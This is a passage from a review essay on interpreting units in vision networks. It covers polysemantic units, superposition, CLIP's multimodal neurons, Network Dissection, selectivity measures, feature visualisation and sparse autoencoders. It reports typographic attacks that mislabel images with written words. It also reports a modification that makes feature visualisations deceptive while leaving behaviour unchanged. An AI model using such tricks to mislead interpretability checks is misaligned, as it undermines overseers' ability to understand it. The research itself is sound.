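| Car lying on its roof | −2 − 2 − 1 | 0 | yes |
| Bicycle leaning below a shop window | 2 + 2 − 1 | 3 | no |

No threshold on the toy unit's response classifies all four pictures correctly. The unit still responds when a part is missing, but more weakly. It rejects wheels above windows, even when the picture shows an overturned car. People still call that a car because their concept doesn't depend on which way up it is.

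The real unit has many more inputs, and some of them may well rule out the bicycle. Those inputs seem less likely to make the unit respond to the overturned car, because they would have to outweigh the negative weights. A different unit could respond to it, though. Judging by the weights, "upright car" is a safer label for this unit than "car". The same question arises one layer earlier, where a wheel unit might respond only to wheels or to any circle with spokes.

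### One unit for cats and cars

Other units fit no single label, and researchers call them polysemantic. Unit 55 in mixed4e (4e:55), for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) concludes that the unit responds to cats or cars, rather than to some pattern shared by headlights and cats' eyes. Feature visualisation for this unit produces a coherent cat head with whiskers and, separately, the chrome and corners of a car. If the unit only detected paired bright spots, the image would not need to include whiskers.

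Joining cats and cars uses the same kind of "or" as joining left-facing and right-facing dogs. The arithmetic alone doesn't show that one union is sensible and the other arbitrary. People have a concept that covers both dog poses but none that covers cats and cars.

Polysemantic units make circuits much harder to read. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them covers 25 possible pairs of meanings. Olah and colleagues think these units form because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over many units. In their example, mixed4c has a dedicated car unit, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly respond to dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs in mixed4c, so a failure to tell them apart can't explain this.

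Mixing can save units without losing the information. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a car adds 0.2 to the activation of each of 25 dog units. A later unit can recover the car by giving each of the 25 a weight of 0.2, for a total of

25 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.

A dog that raises one of the units to 1 adds only 0.2 to this total, so a threshold of 0.5 separates dogs from cars. A car also changes each dog unit by only 0.2. The scheme fails when too many dog units are active at once, because a picture that fully activates five of them also gives a total of 1. It therefore works best for things that rarely appear together.

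The car feature is a direction almost at right angles to the direction of each dog unit. A space with n dimensions can hold only n directions exactly at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

If networks store features this way, people should find combinations of units easier to interpret than single units. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) tested this on ResNet-50 with 560 participants. Each participant saw nine pictures that strongly activated either a unit or a learned combination of units, then chose which of two other pictures belonged with them. Participants did better with the combinations, especially in the deepest layers. This supports the idea that single units mix features. But the task measures whether the pictures look alike to people, so it doesn't show whether the separated features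 are concepts or textures.

### Photographs, drawings and written names

InceptionV1 contains a unit that responds to photographs of people's faces but hardly responds to drawings of faces, which suggests that it depends on something about how a photographed face looks. Goh and colleagues compared it with unit 244 in the penultimate layer of a CLIP model. The CLIP unit responds to photographs of someone in a Spider-Man costume, comic-book drawings of Spider-Man and an image of the word "spider". In 2005 neuroscientists had found neurons in the human brain that responded in the same way to photographs of Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name.

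Goh and colleagues examined 50 units from the last convolutional layer and could interpret 76% of them, while 18% were polysemantic and 6% made no sense to them. They also studied a unit for Donald Trump by sorting about 650 images without seeing the activations. Of the images that activated the unit more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% were related to him. The unit also responded, more weakly, to people associated with him, such as Mike Pence. Goh and colleagues compare these units to topics because they respond to associated things. A unit for yellow, for instance, responds to the written words "banana" and "lemon".

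CLIP may have information about a topic even if it has no unit for it. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same research, reports that CLIP could often recognise photographs of San Francisco, although the team never found a San Francisco unit.

Because the model responds to writing, text added to a picture can make the model misclassify it. When Goh and colleagues wrote "pizza" eight times across a picture of a chihuahua, the model gave "pizza" a probability of 84% and "chihuahua" 1.5%. They then tried several texts on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing 7 to 8% of the pixels. The model classified 95% of the pictures as waste containers when the text was "trash", and 62% as great white sharks when it was "shark". It classified 47% as Siamese cats when the text was "meow", and 36% as piggy banks when it was three dollar signs.

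These results can support either side. A photograph of a spider and the letters of "spider" have no shape in common, so no single geometric pattern explains a unit that responds to both. The dollar signs are stronger evidence of abstraction, because they don't spell the name of a piggy bank and are related to one only by meaning. Yet a few letter shapes are enough to produce the response with no spider or piggy bank in the picture, whereas someone who has the concept of a pizza knows that the word "pizza" on a photograph of a dog is not a pizza.

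Much of the disagreement goes away once the concept is stated precisely. A unit that responds to the word "pizza" is right as a detector of pictures related to pizza but wrong as a detector of pizzas. Training on captions does little to make CLIP separate the two, since a picture with "pizza" written on it usually has a caption about pizza. In the classification test, CLIP then has to pick which object is present, with no option such as "chihuahua with writing on it".

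Some units, however, suggest that letter shapes themselves matter. Goh and colleagues found one that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. These have little in common except their first letters, but the unit also responds to other things connected with them. Goh and colleagues call such units "conjoined" and admit that the overlaps could be coincidences.

### Separate routes for words and objects

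Newer models still make these errors. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark in which written labels lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested CLIP on 90 pictures of colour words in conflicting ink, such as "red" written in blue. CLIP placed 87 of them closer to the written word than to the ink colour.

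In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) also located where information about written words enters the class token in several CLIP vision transformers. At each layer, they trained simple classifiers on the class token, one set to identify the object in the picture and another to identify the word written over it. Information about the object built up gradually through the layers, while information about the word was scarce in the first half and then rose sharply.

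The rise followed a few attention heads, the parallel components of each attention step, that drew heavily on the patches containing text. Hufe and colleagues switched off these heads' contributions to the class token, and never had to remove more than about a tenth of a model's heads. Accuracy on pictures with misleading labels improved by up to 22%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than 1%.

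In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined what the late heads represent. Features in some heads responded to pictures of one kind of object, such as mallards. Features in others responded to pictures that had only text in common. Many heads fell in between. Averaged over five models, accuracy was 81.5% on clean pictures and between 46% and 58% on four sets of pictures with misleading labels. Suppressing the heads that respond to text raised accuracy on those four sets to between 70% and 82% and lowered it on clean pictures by one percentage point.

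Removing the word heads damaged object recognition much less than it should have if CLIP merged the word and the object into one representation early on. CLIP appears to process writing and appearance largely separately and combine them late, somewhat as it does with the two paths for dog heads. That favours the "or" reading of the multimodal units. The evidence is indirect, because Goh and colleagues studied a convolutional version of CLIP and the later experiments used vision transformers. Nobody in these studies disabled the word pathway and then checked whether the Spider-Man unit still responded to drawings.

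The routes also merge more for some concepts than for others. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) reports that some CLIP units respond to any written word, some to a particular colour word, and some to a colour whether it appears as a word, as ink or as a background. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) describes a similar mixture for dogs in a vision-language model. One feature for dogs and another for dogs' tongues respond to both pictures and text, but a feature for pugs responds only to pictures, and one for pomeranians only to text.

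## Whether units labelled as object detectors detect objects

A network can learn to recognise scenes such as bedrooms and airfields without being given any object labels. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) examined such a network in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. The network learned from 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories. It used the architecture of AlexNet, a 2012 design with five convolutional layers followed by three layers in which each unit connects to every unit in the previous layer.

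Online workers looked at the 60 image regions that activated each unit most, named what the regions had in common and marked any that didn't fit. In each layer, around 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their regions. The themes in early layers were mostly colours and simple elements, while many in later layers were objects, such as lamps. The scene network even had more object units than a network of the same design trained on ImageNet, whose labels are objects.

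The scene network was trained without labels for lamps, so lamps must have been useful for telling scenes apart. Objects can help with this because bedrooms, for example, vary in layout but nearly always contain a bed. Zhou and colleagues tested this by repeatedly deleting the segment of a picture whose removal least lowered the score for the correct scene, until the network got the scene wrong. The parts left in bedroom pictures included the bed in 87% of cases, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%.

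They also measured how much of a picture each unit uses, by sliding a small patch across the picture and recording where it changed the unit's activation. Units at the end of the convolutional layers could in theory use a square 195 pixels wide, but in practice they used about 72. A bus that fills the picture is much bigger than that, so a "bus" unit at this depth responds to some piece of a bus, which may also appear on other things.

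### How Network Dissection assigns a label

Asking people about every unit is slow. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the job with a method called *Network Dissection*. It uses a collection of pictures with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. For most of these, the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears. The method then treats each unit as if its only task were to outline one of the concepts:

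1. Run every picture through the network and find the threshold T that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the picture, and keep the region M where the activation is above T.
3. For each concept, compare M with the region L that carries the concept's label. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area in both regions divided by the area in either, with both areas summed over the pictures: IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|.
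4. Give the unit the label with the highest IoU, if that is above 0.04.

The cut-off of 0.04 is low. If M and L have the same area and share a fraction s of it, the IoU is s / (2 − s), so a unit can be labelled "bus" when only 8% of its active region lies on buses. But the measure also limits how high a unit can score. Because the unit counts as active at only 0.5% of positions, its IoU with a concept that covers 10% of all pixels can be at most about 0.05, even if every active position is on the concept. A network built to outline objects, which the same group used in later work, has an average IoU of 23.4% on objects.

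Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) checked the labels against human judgement in a longer account, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. They started with the units of the scene-trained AlexNet whose human-written descriptions other people had accepted. For each type, the table gives its share of these units (materials and scenes make up the rest) and how often raters accepted the automatic label.

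| Layer | Units with an accepted description | Colour | Texture | Part | Object | Automatic label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 63% | 33% | 0% | 4% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 36% | 42% | 0% | 17% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 18% | 26% | 5% | 44% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 7% | 28% | 7% | 49% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 6% | 12% | 8% | 59% | 71% |

Raters accepted the human descriptions more often than the method's labels, from 76% to 91% of the time depending on the layer. Some of the disagreements between people and the method are over whether a unit detects an object or a pattern. In the fourth layer, the method labelled one unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where people had written "windows". One GoogLeNet unit published as an example of a concept detector responds to both jets and white ellipsoids.

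With 1,197 labels to choose from, some would fit units by chance. As a control, the researchers replaced the 256 units of the last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them, which together carry exactly the same information. The method then found 80% fewer distinct concepts. The network still performed about as well with the mixtures, reaching 51.7% accuracy after its upper layers were retrained, compared with 51.9% with the original units. So the labels do reflect something about the individual units.

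In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and continued training it on scenes. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, 139 kept their concept and 117 changed, including one that went from white dogs to waterfalls. They judged that the old and new concepts had a similar shape in 47 cases, a similar texture in 31 and a similar colour in 18, but were similar kinds of object in only 13. This suggests that many of the units might respond to a visual pattern and get their label from whichever object most often shows that pattern in the training pictures.

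### Removing the labelled units

The best evidence for the labels comes from switching units off. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, with a VGG-16 network trained on 365 kinds of scene. To label the units, they used a slightly looser threshold than before, the top 1% of activations, and the same 4% cut-off. The 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the units matched fewer object classes (28) and slightly more parts (25).

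They then ranked the units by how much removing each one reduced the network's accuracy at telling a given scene from all others, where guessing would score 50%. For ski resorts, the top four units were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree.

| Units removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
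| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held across scenes. Removing a scene's 20 most important units lowered accuracy on that scene to 53.0% on average, a much larger effect than the small ones Freiesleben cites from removing single units. The units with the best IoU also tended to matter to the most scenes.

As with the "snow" unit in the first section, removing these units shows that the network relies on them but not what they respond to. Another experiment in the same paper gives more direct evidence. Bau and colleagues altered a photograph of a ski resort imperceptibly until the network classified it as a bedroom. The activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree units fell, and those of units labelled bed, head and sofa rose in places where there were no such objects. They offer this as an explanation of how the attack works, and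 it is a good one, but it also means that a "bed" unit can be strongly active when the picture contains no bed, nor anything a person would mistake for one.

Results from a network that generates pictures of churches suggest instead that some units represent objects. Forcing 20 "door" units to a high activation made the network draw a door whose size and style suited the building. The same change in the middle of a tree or the sky produced almost nothing. If the units just drew a fixed pattern of pixels, the effect wouldn't depend on the surroundings. However, these units help to draw objects rather than detect them, so the result is only weak evidence about units in a classifier.

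### One bus unit, several measures

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) asked *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* and answered no. Among other tests, they took units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors and showed them 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which contained buses. One of these units was unit 828 in layer mixed4e of a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the same layer as the unit for cats and cars.

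| Measure | Result for unit 828 |
|---|---|
| IoU with buses | .10 |
| Images with any activation | 100% of buses, 72.6% of others |
| Mean activation | 109.4 for buses, 17.6 for others |
| Class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS) | .72 |
| Precision (share of buses in the top 100 images) | .45 |

CCMAS is the difference between the two means divided by their sum:

(109.4 − 17.6) / (109.4 + 17.6) = 91.8 / 127.0 = .72.

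A score of 1 would mean that only buses activate the unit, and a score of 0 that buses activate it no more than other things do. By this measure the unit looks quite selective, and its IoU easily exceeds the threshold for a bus detector. But it fails the 2014 standard, which required a precision above .75. If the unit counts as "on" whenever its activation is above zero, it is a very poor bus detector, because it is on for every picture of a bus and about 72,000 other pictures.

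These results are compatible because they summarise different parts of the same two overlapping distributions. The means show that buses activate the unit more on average. Precision depends only on the highest activations. There are 332 pictures without buses for every bus, so a tiny fraction of them with unusually high activations can fill much of the top 100. The 55 that appear there are about one in 1,800 of all the pictures without buses. A precision of .45 is poor for a detector but 150 times what chance would give. The top 100 also contains only 45 of the 300 buses, so the other 85% activate the unit less than some pictures without buses do.

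The measures don't even rank units in the same order. Gale and colleagues list 25 "bus" units in this layer. The one with the highest IoU, .11, had no buses among its top 100 images, and the one with the highest precision, .58, had an IoU of .08. This may be partly because the two tests used different pictures, and one scored regions while the other scored whole images.

CCMAS also has problems. A unit that responded to a single picture of a bus and to nothing else would get a perfect score despite missing all other buses. One unit in AlexNet scored .813 for maypoles and .808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among the images that activated it most was the orangutan.

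Of the 60 images that most activated one AlexNet unit, 59 were of monarch butterflies, so the unit is an excellent monarch detector by the 2014 standard. But 72 of the 1,241 monarchs in the test set didn't activate it at all. A lower threshold, chosen to best separate monarchs from everything else, caught most of the monarchs, but almost all the images above it were of something else. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to unknown features that are more common in monarchs than in other classes.

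That conclusion is probably right, though the false alarms are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Bau and colleagues found an airplane unit, number 150, in their scene network. A simple threshold on it separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 85.6% (the average of its accuracy on airplanes and on everything else). If it was equally accurate on both, then in 100,000 pictures with 200 airplanes, it would find 171 of the airplanes and raise about 14,400 false alarms, so 99% of its alarms would be false. These false alarms matter to anyone who wants to find airplanes with the unit alone, but a network that combines it with 511 other units can do well despite them.

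Gale and colleagues accept that it is a matter of terminology how selective a unit must be to count as an object detector. They suggest, as one reasonable standard, that there should be some threshold at which hits outnumber both misses and false alarms. The bus unit meets neither condition at the cut-off of 100 images.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) have since compared 18 such measures in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They start with an imaginary unit that responds to pets and six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The share of pictures activating the unit that fit the label is 1 for both "pet" and "animal". The share of pictures fitting the label that activate the unit is 1 for both "pet" and "dog". Of these three measures, only IoU is higher for "pet" than for both other labels, at 1 compared with .67 for "dog" and .5 for "animal".

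They turned this into two tests. One removes half of a concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow, and the other doubles the number of labels by adding random ones, which makes it too broad. A sound measure's score should fall in both cases. Only five did so reliably: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU and two standard measures that balance misses against false alarms. Judging a unit by its top images does not detect labels that are too broad, and comparing mean activations, as CCMAS does in a slightly different form, does not detect labels that are too narrow. In most cases the measure failed because the concept was rare, which is also what matters for the buses.

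Network Dissection uses a better kind of measure (IoU) than its critics' precision or CCMAS, but its cut-off is a weak point. An IoU of .10 is evidence that a unit has some connection with buses, but it is generous to call the unit a bus detector on that basis.

### Whether weak activations matter

A defender of the labels can reply that the strength of an activation matters. The next layer multiplies each activation by a weight, so a typical picture of a bus has about six times as much effect through unit 828 as a typical picture of something else. Other units may well cancel the small contributions. On this view, a unit's meaning lies in its strong activations, so counting every picture above zero is the wrong way to test its label. Olah and colleagues reasoned similarly when they weighted the curve detector's activations by their size.

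The reply works for comparing one bus with one other picture, but less well for the unit's overall behaviour. In the test set, the 300 buses contribute a total activation of about 33,000 (300 × 109.4), and the other pictures contribute about 1,755,000 (99,700 × 17.6). Buses therefore account for less than 2% of the unit's total activation, whereas curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the curve detector's. Buses would account for a larger share in a collection of street scenes, but a network trained on ImageNet has to handle the mix of pictures found there.

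In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed participants nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. Participants then saw two new photographs and picked the one they thought activated the unit more. They didn't have to name anything, so the test measures whether people can predict a unit's response, whatever they think it represents. The study had more than 1,900 participants and covered 767 units from nine networks.

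When the two new photographs also came from the extremes, people were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then made the test harder for two of the networks by using photographs with less extreme activations, starting at the 99th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply, even though a photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do. The distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, which gave no sign that the unit was doing something different at these levels.

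People could predict activations at the very top of the range, where researchers collect their example images, but were much worse just below it. This weakens the claim that strong activations carry the meaning. A label based on those examples may be accurate for a few photographs in a thousand but of little use for the rest.

Zimmermann and colleagues found that networks with more weights or more training images were no easier to understand. They had expected larger networks to be easier, perhaps because these have enough units to give each feature its own. The networks they tested ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million, and from a million training images to 400 million. Two of the newest designs, including a vision transformer, were harder to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Networks whose decisions were more like people's weren't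 easier to predict either. The study tested only single units, so it doesn't show whether combinations of units would be easier to understand.

### What a preferred image leaves out

In the same study, people did worse when the example images came from feature visualisation than when they were photographs. In the harder version of the test, people who saw visualisations scored close to chance.

Gale and colleagues generated 100 images that strongly activated each of several thousand AlexNet units, using a second network to make the images realistic. They then asked volunteers whether each unit's images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of volunteers said yes for 59% of the output units, which are trained to respond to particular classes, but for less than 5% of units in the two hidden layers tested. Even a clear answer could be misleading. People saw dogs in the images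 for one unit, and the photograph that activated it most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS) was "monitor".

Geirhos and colleagues, who built the circuit that disguised a feather unit as a doughnut unit, also misled visualisations without using a classifier to recognise synthetic images. They gave each unit in a layer of ResNet-50 an extra component that stays at zero for every natural image and takes over only when the activation is far higher. All 512 visualisations in the layer then looked nearly identical, but the network's accuracy didn't change. This works because optimisation pushes a unit well beyond the activations that photographs produce, and the unit may behave differently at those levels.

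Their check on an unmodified InceptionV1 suggests that this is a problem in practice too. They used the output units, because their correct labels are known, and compared the activations each visualisation produced with those produced by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored around 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third.

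Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can learn from preferred images alone. Suppose a unit's activation runs from 0 to 1, and someone knows exactly which images produce the highest and lowest values. They could guess 0.5 for every other image and never be wrong by more than 0.5. No rule can guarantee a smaller maximum error for neural networks in general, because for any unit and any rule, there is another possible unit with the same two extreme images for which the rule is wrong by at least 0.5 on some image. No rule can even guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new image's activation will be closer to the highest or lowest value.

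The theorem covers the worst case, so the other unit might be one that training would never produce. In practice, researchers can also examine photographs and weights, which added a lot to the evidence about the curve detectors. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore what a unit might do, and other methods to confirm it.

### Faces in untrained networks and in monkeys

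Faces also provide a check on what selectivity can show. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) reports that a network with random weights contained units selective for faces and others selective for different kinds of object. A simple classifier could use the face-selective units to tell faces from other pictures.

A network with random weights has learned nothing about faces, so any unit in it that is selective for faces must be responding to some arrangement of light and dark that is more common in the face pictures than in the others. A unit's selectivity for faces therefore doesn't, on its own, show that training has given the network a concept of a face. Training could still refine this accidental selectivity into something less superficial. But anyone who claims that a trained unit detects faces should at least show that it separates faces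 from other pictures better than the best units in an untrained copy of the network.

The other check comes from neurons in monkeys that respond more to faces than to other objects, which many researchers regard as the model of a real object detector. In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) recorded from such neurons in macaques while an algorithm gradually changed synthetic images to increase a neuron's response. The resulting images activated the neurons strongly, but people judged them to be clearly different from real faces. Natural pictures that looked more like a face to people also tended to activate the neurons more, but this relationship disappeared for the synthetic images.

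The macaque neurons therefore fail the optimisation test much as artificial units do. The researchers propose that the neurons respond to visual features that usually belong to faces. Another possible conclusion, compatible with the first, is that the test is too strict for any single cell or unit, and that an animal recognises faces using many neurons together. Under either conclusion, the comparison with the brain doesn't support the claim that single units represent objects. Feucht and Bau note that Gabriel Kreiman, a co-author of the macaque study and one of the neuroscientists behind the 2005 finding about Halle Berry, has come to doubt the line of work that finding belongs to.

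### Checking labels that a machine has written

Researchers increasingly leave the labelling to AI models that can describe pictures in words, which removes the fixed list of concepts but makes it more important to check the results. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) worked out how many test pictures such a check needs. They apply the statistics of machine learning because labelling a unit is like machine learning in reverse. It looks for a human concept that fits part of a network, rather than a network that fits a human concept.

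One of their results concerns a common measure called AUROC, the chance that a random picture of the concept activates the unit more than a random picture without it. If the concept appears in a fraction ρ of n test pictures, then with probability 1 − δ the measured value is within

√( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

of the true one. With 100,000 pictures and δ = .05, the margin is .009 for a concept that appears in half of them. For one as rare as the buses in Gale's test, at 0.3%, it is .079. Getting that down to .009 would take about 84 times as many pictures. Choosing the best of many labels widens the margin further, because each extra label is another chance for a lucky match.

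Testing on more pictures of the same kind won't reveal every wrong label. Yan and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray model with a unit labelled "lung opacity" that actually responds to markings specific to one hospital. If the markings and the opacity always occur together in the test set, every measure, including the five that passed Oikarinen's tests, gives the two labels the same score.

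*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) addresses this by pairing each of the 30 images that activate a unit most with the most similar image, as judged by CLIP, that activates the unit less than average. A vision-language model then proposes labels based on both groups. If the first group shows dogs on grass and the second shows dogs on snow, "dog" is a poor description of the difference. Labels from this procedure described the units more faithfully than labels from the top images alone, and automatic labelling methods chose them about 30% more often. The method depends on the image collection containing sufficiently similar images that activate the unit less than average.

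Another approach is to test units on generated pictures. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) has an image generator draw several examples of each candidate label and records the unit's average activation for each label. The label's score is its position between the lowest and highest averages, so the label whose pictures activate the unit most gets 1. This can separate things that always occur together in photographs, because a generator can draw a dog almost anywhere. But Oikarinen and colleagues found that such tests favour labels that are too narrow, since the generated pictures of one label leave out everything else that might activate the unit. A unit that responds to fur would score well on "dog", and the mistake would show up only if the candidates also included something like "fur coat".

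## Features spread over many units

A network can have a feature for buses even if none of its units detects buses well, because a later layer can recover a feature that is spread over many units, as with the car stored among dog units. In the random mixtures that Zhou and colleagues tested, for example, most of the concept labels disappeared, but accuracy barely changed.

Suppose a network stores three features in a layer with two units. A wheel changes the activations along the direction (1, 0), fur along (0, 1) and leaves along (0.6, 0.8).

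| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel at strength 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fur at strength 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Leaves at strength 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Wheel at strength 1.2 beside fur at strength 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Someone who examined the units one at a time would find that unit 1 responds to wheels and leaves, and unit 2 to fur and leaves. They would find no unit that responds only to leaves, although leaves have their own direction.

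### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

In a real network nobody knows the directions in advance, so an SAE has to learn them from the activations. It approximates each activation vector x as

x̂ = b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Here each d_i is a direction of length 1 from a learned dictionary, f_i(x) is its strength (zero or positive), and b is a constant vector. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the layer has units. Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, give a common version of the training objective, which is to minimise

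‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the total strength of the directions in use, and λ sets the balance between them. Many newer SAEs drop the second term and keep only the k strongest directions.

In the example, the activations (1.2, 1.6) are exactly 2 times the leaf direction, but they are also 1.2 times the wheel direction plus 1.6 times the fur direction. Both descriptions reconstruct x perfectly. With λ = 0.1, the first costs 0.2 and the second 0.28, so the objective favours leaves. (The penalty also pulls the best strength slightly below 2, to 1.95.)

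That answer is right for the third picture and wrong for the fourth. The two pictures produce identical activations, so no method could distinguish them using this layer alone. The SAE's answer depends on the assumption that few features are present at once, which is probably true if leaves are common and wheels rarely appear beside fur.

### Blocks of directions

A single direction records how strongly something is present but not which version of it. Block-sparse featurizers, the method behind the loop of curve orientations, replace each direction with a block of several. Fel and colleagues write the reconstruction as

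x̂ = Σ z_g D_g, summed over the active blocks g

D_g is a set of b directions, and z_g is a list of b coordinates, which may be negative. In the simplest version, the featurizer keeps the k blocks with the greatest length ‖z_g‖ and sets the others to zero. The length gives the strength of the feature, and the position within the block gives its variant. In one block for rabbit faces, for example, the eyes are in one region and the nose is in another.

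Fel and colleagues compared this with an ordinary SAE by counting the bits needed to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy. Blocks save bits partly because specifying which directions are active takes fewer of them. Choosing 2 blocks out of 8 takes log₂ 28, or about 4.8 bits. If each block has two directions, choosing the same number of directions individually means choosing 4 out of 16, which takes log₂ 1,820, or about 10.8 bits. Larger blocks also leave less of the activation unexplained, but they need more coordinates.

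On DINOv3, a successor to DINO, the shortest descriptions came from blocks of two to four dimensions. When Fel and colleagues allowed blocks of up to 16 dimensions, the average block still used only about three. They measured this with the stable rank, which is the total squared size of a block's coordinates divided by the squared size along its strongest direction. A block with squared sizes of 5, 5 and 2 along its three directions has a stable rank of 12/5, or 2.4.

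This is a count of dimensions in activation space, so it doesn't show whether a block represents a concept or a pattern of light and dark. A smoothly turning curve needs at least two dimensions, and so might the range of dog breeds. One of the DINOv3 blocks runs from leafy cabbage to cauliflower. Its feature visualisations change gradually along this range, which could reflect a concept of related vegetables or a gradual change in texture.

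### Whether people recognise the patterns

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, compared units with directions using an automatic score instead of human judges. They clustered the activations in an early layer of a ResNet-50 and used the clusters as directions. They scored each unit or direction by the average similarity of the five images that activated it most. They had checked the similarity measure against people's answers about units, and the two agreed moderately well in early layers.

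The cluster directions scored higher than the units. Klindt and colleagues then used three measures of similarity to simulate Zimmermann's test, in which people pick the picture that activates a unit more. The directions' advantage was largest when the measure compared only average colour, which has little to do with objects, and smallest when it compared category labels.

For *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) recruited 481 people for three online experiments and analysed the answers of the 392 who completed them successfully. The paper is a revised version of *Local vs distributed representations*, so the two don't count as independent evidence.

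For each of 80 units in a network, the researchers took the 300 photographs that activated it most. They split the layer's activations on these photographs into ten directions using non-negative matrix factorisation, an older relative of the SAE in which the directions and their strengths can't be negative. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest. As in the earlier version, participants chose which of two new photographs belonged with nine examples, and participants could also see nine contrasting photographs.

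| Experiment | Participants analysed | Correct, units | Correct, directions | Difference | Effect size r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: ResNet-50 | 133 | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 points | .27 |
| II: ResNet-50, matched categories | 130 | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 points | .42 |
| III: VGG-16, matched categories | 129 | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 points | .22 |

Guessing would give 50%. The effect size r is the test statistic z (3.12, 4.83 and 2.46) divided by the square root of the number of participants. By the usual rule of thumb, an r of .1 is small, .3 is medium and .5 is large.

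The second experiment tried to remove a shortcut that participants could use in the first. If the contrasting photographs showed monkeys, a participant could reject a new photograph of a monkey without finding any pattern in the nine examples. Colin and colleagues therefore chose contrasting photographs from the same ImageNet categories as the examples, or from related ones. The directions' advantage should have shrunk if it had come from the shortcut, but it nearly doubled. But after inspecting the trials by hand, they judged that the control had only partly worked.

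People's accuracy for directions rose with depth in both networks (correlations of .35 and .38), while the trend for units was weaker and not statistically significant. The directions also affected the networks' classifications at least as much as the units did. People did better on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16 with directions, but not with units. Zimmermann's finding that newer networks are no easier to understand may therefore hold only for single units.

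The design favours the directions in one respect, because each was the most prominent of ten found within one unit's own top photographs. The experiments show that researchers can usually extract at least one cleaner pattern from a unit, but they don't show that most directions in a large dictionary are clean.

Colin and colleagues measured what they call "visual coherence", which is high when people can see what a set of images has in common and recognise it in a new image. Nine photographs of dogs are visually coherent, but so are nine photographs of fur, nine orange objects or nine scenes with a diagonal line. People can agree that images share a pattern even when the pattern isn't a concept or they don't agree on what it is.

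### What different tasks draw from DINOv2

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found that SAE features, like AlexNet's units, shift from simple visual patterns in early layers to more meaningful categories in late ones. The last layers may still contain features that don't represent objects.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (*Into the Rabbit Hull*, 2025) trained an SAE with 32,000 directions on the output of DINOv2. The SAE described each output vector with about eight directions and reproduced more than 88% of the variance. To find which features matter for a task, they trained a linear classifier or predictor on DINOv2's output and multiplied each feature's average activation by its direction's weight for the task.

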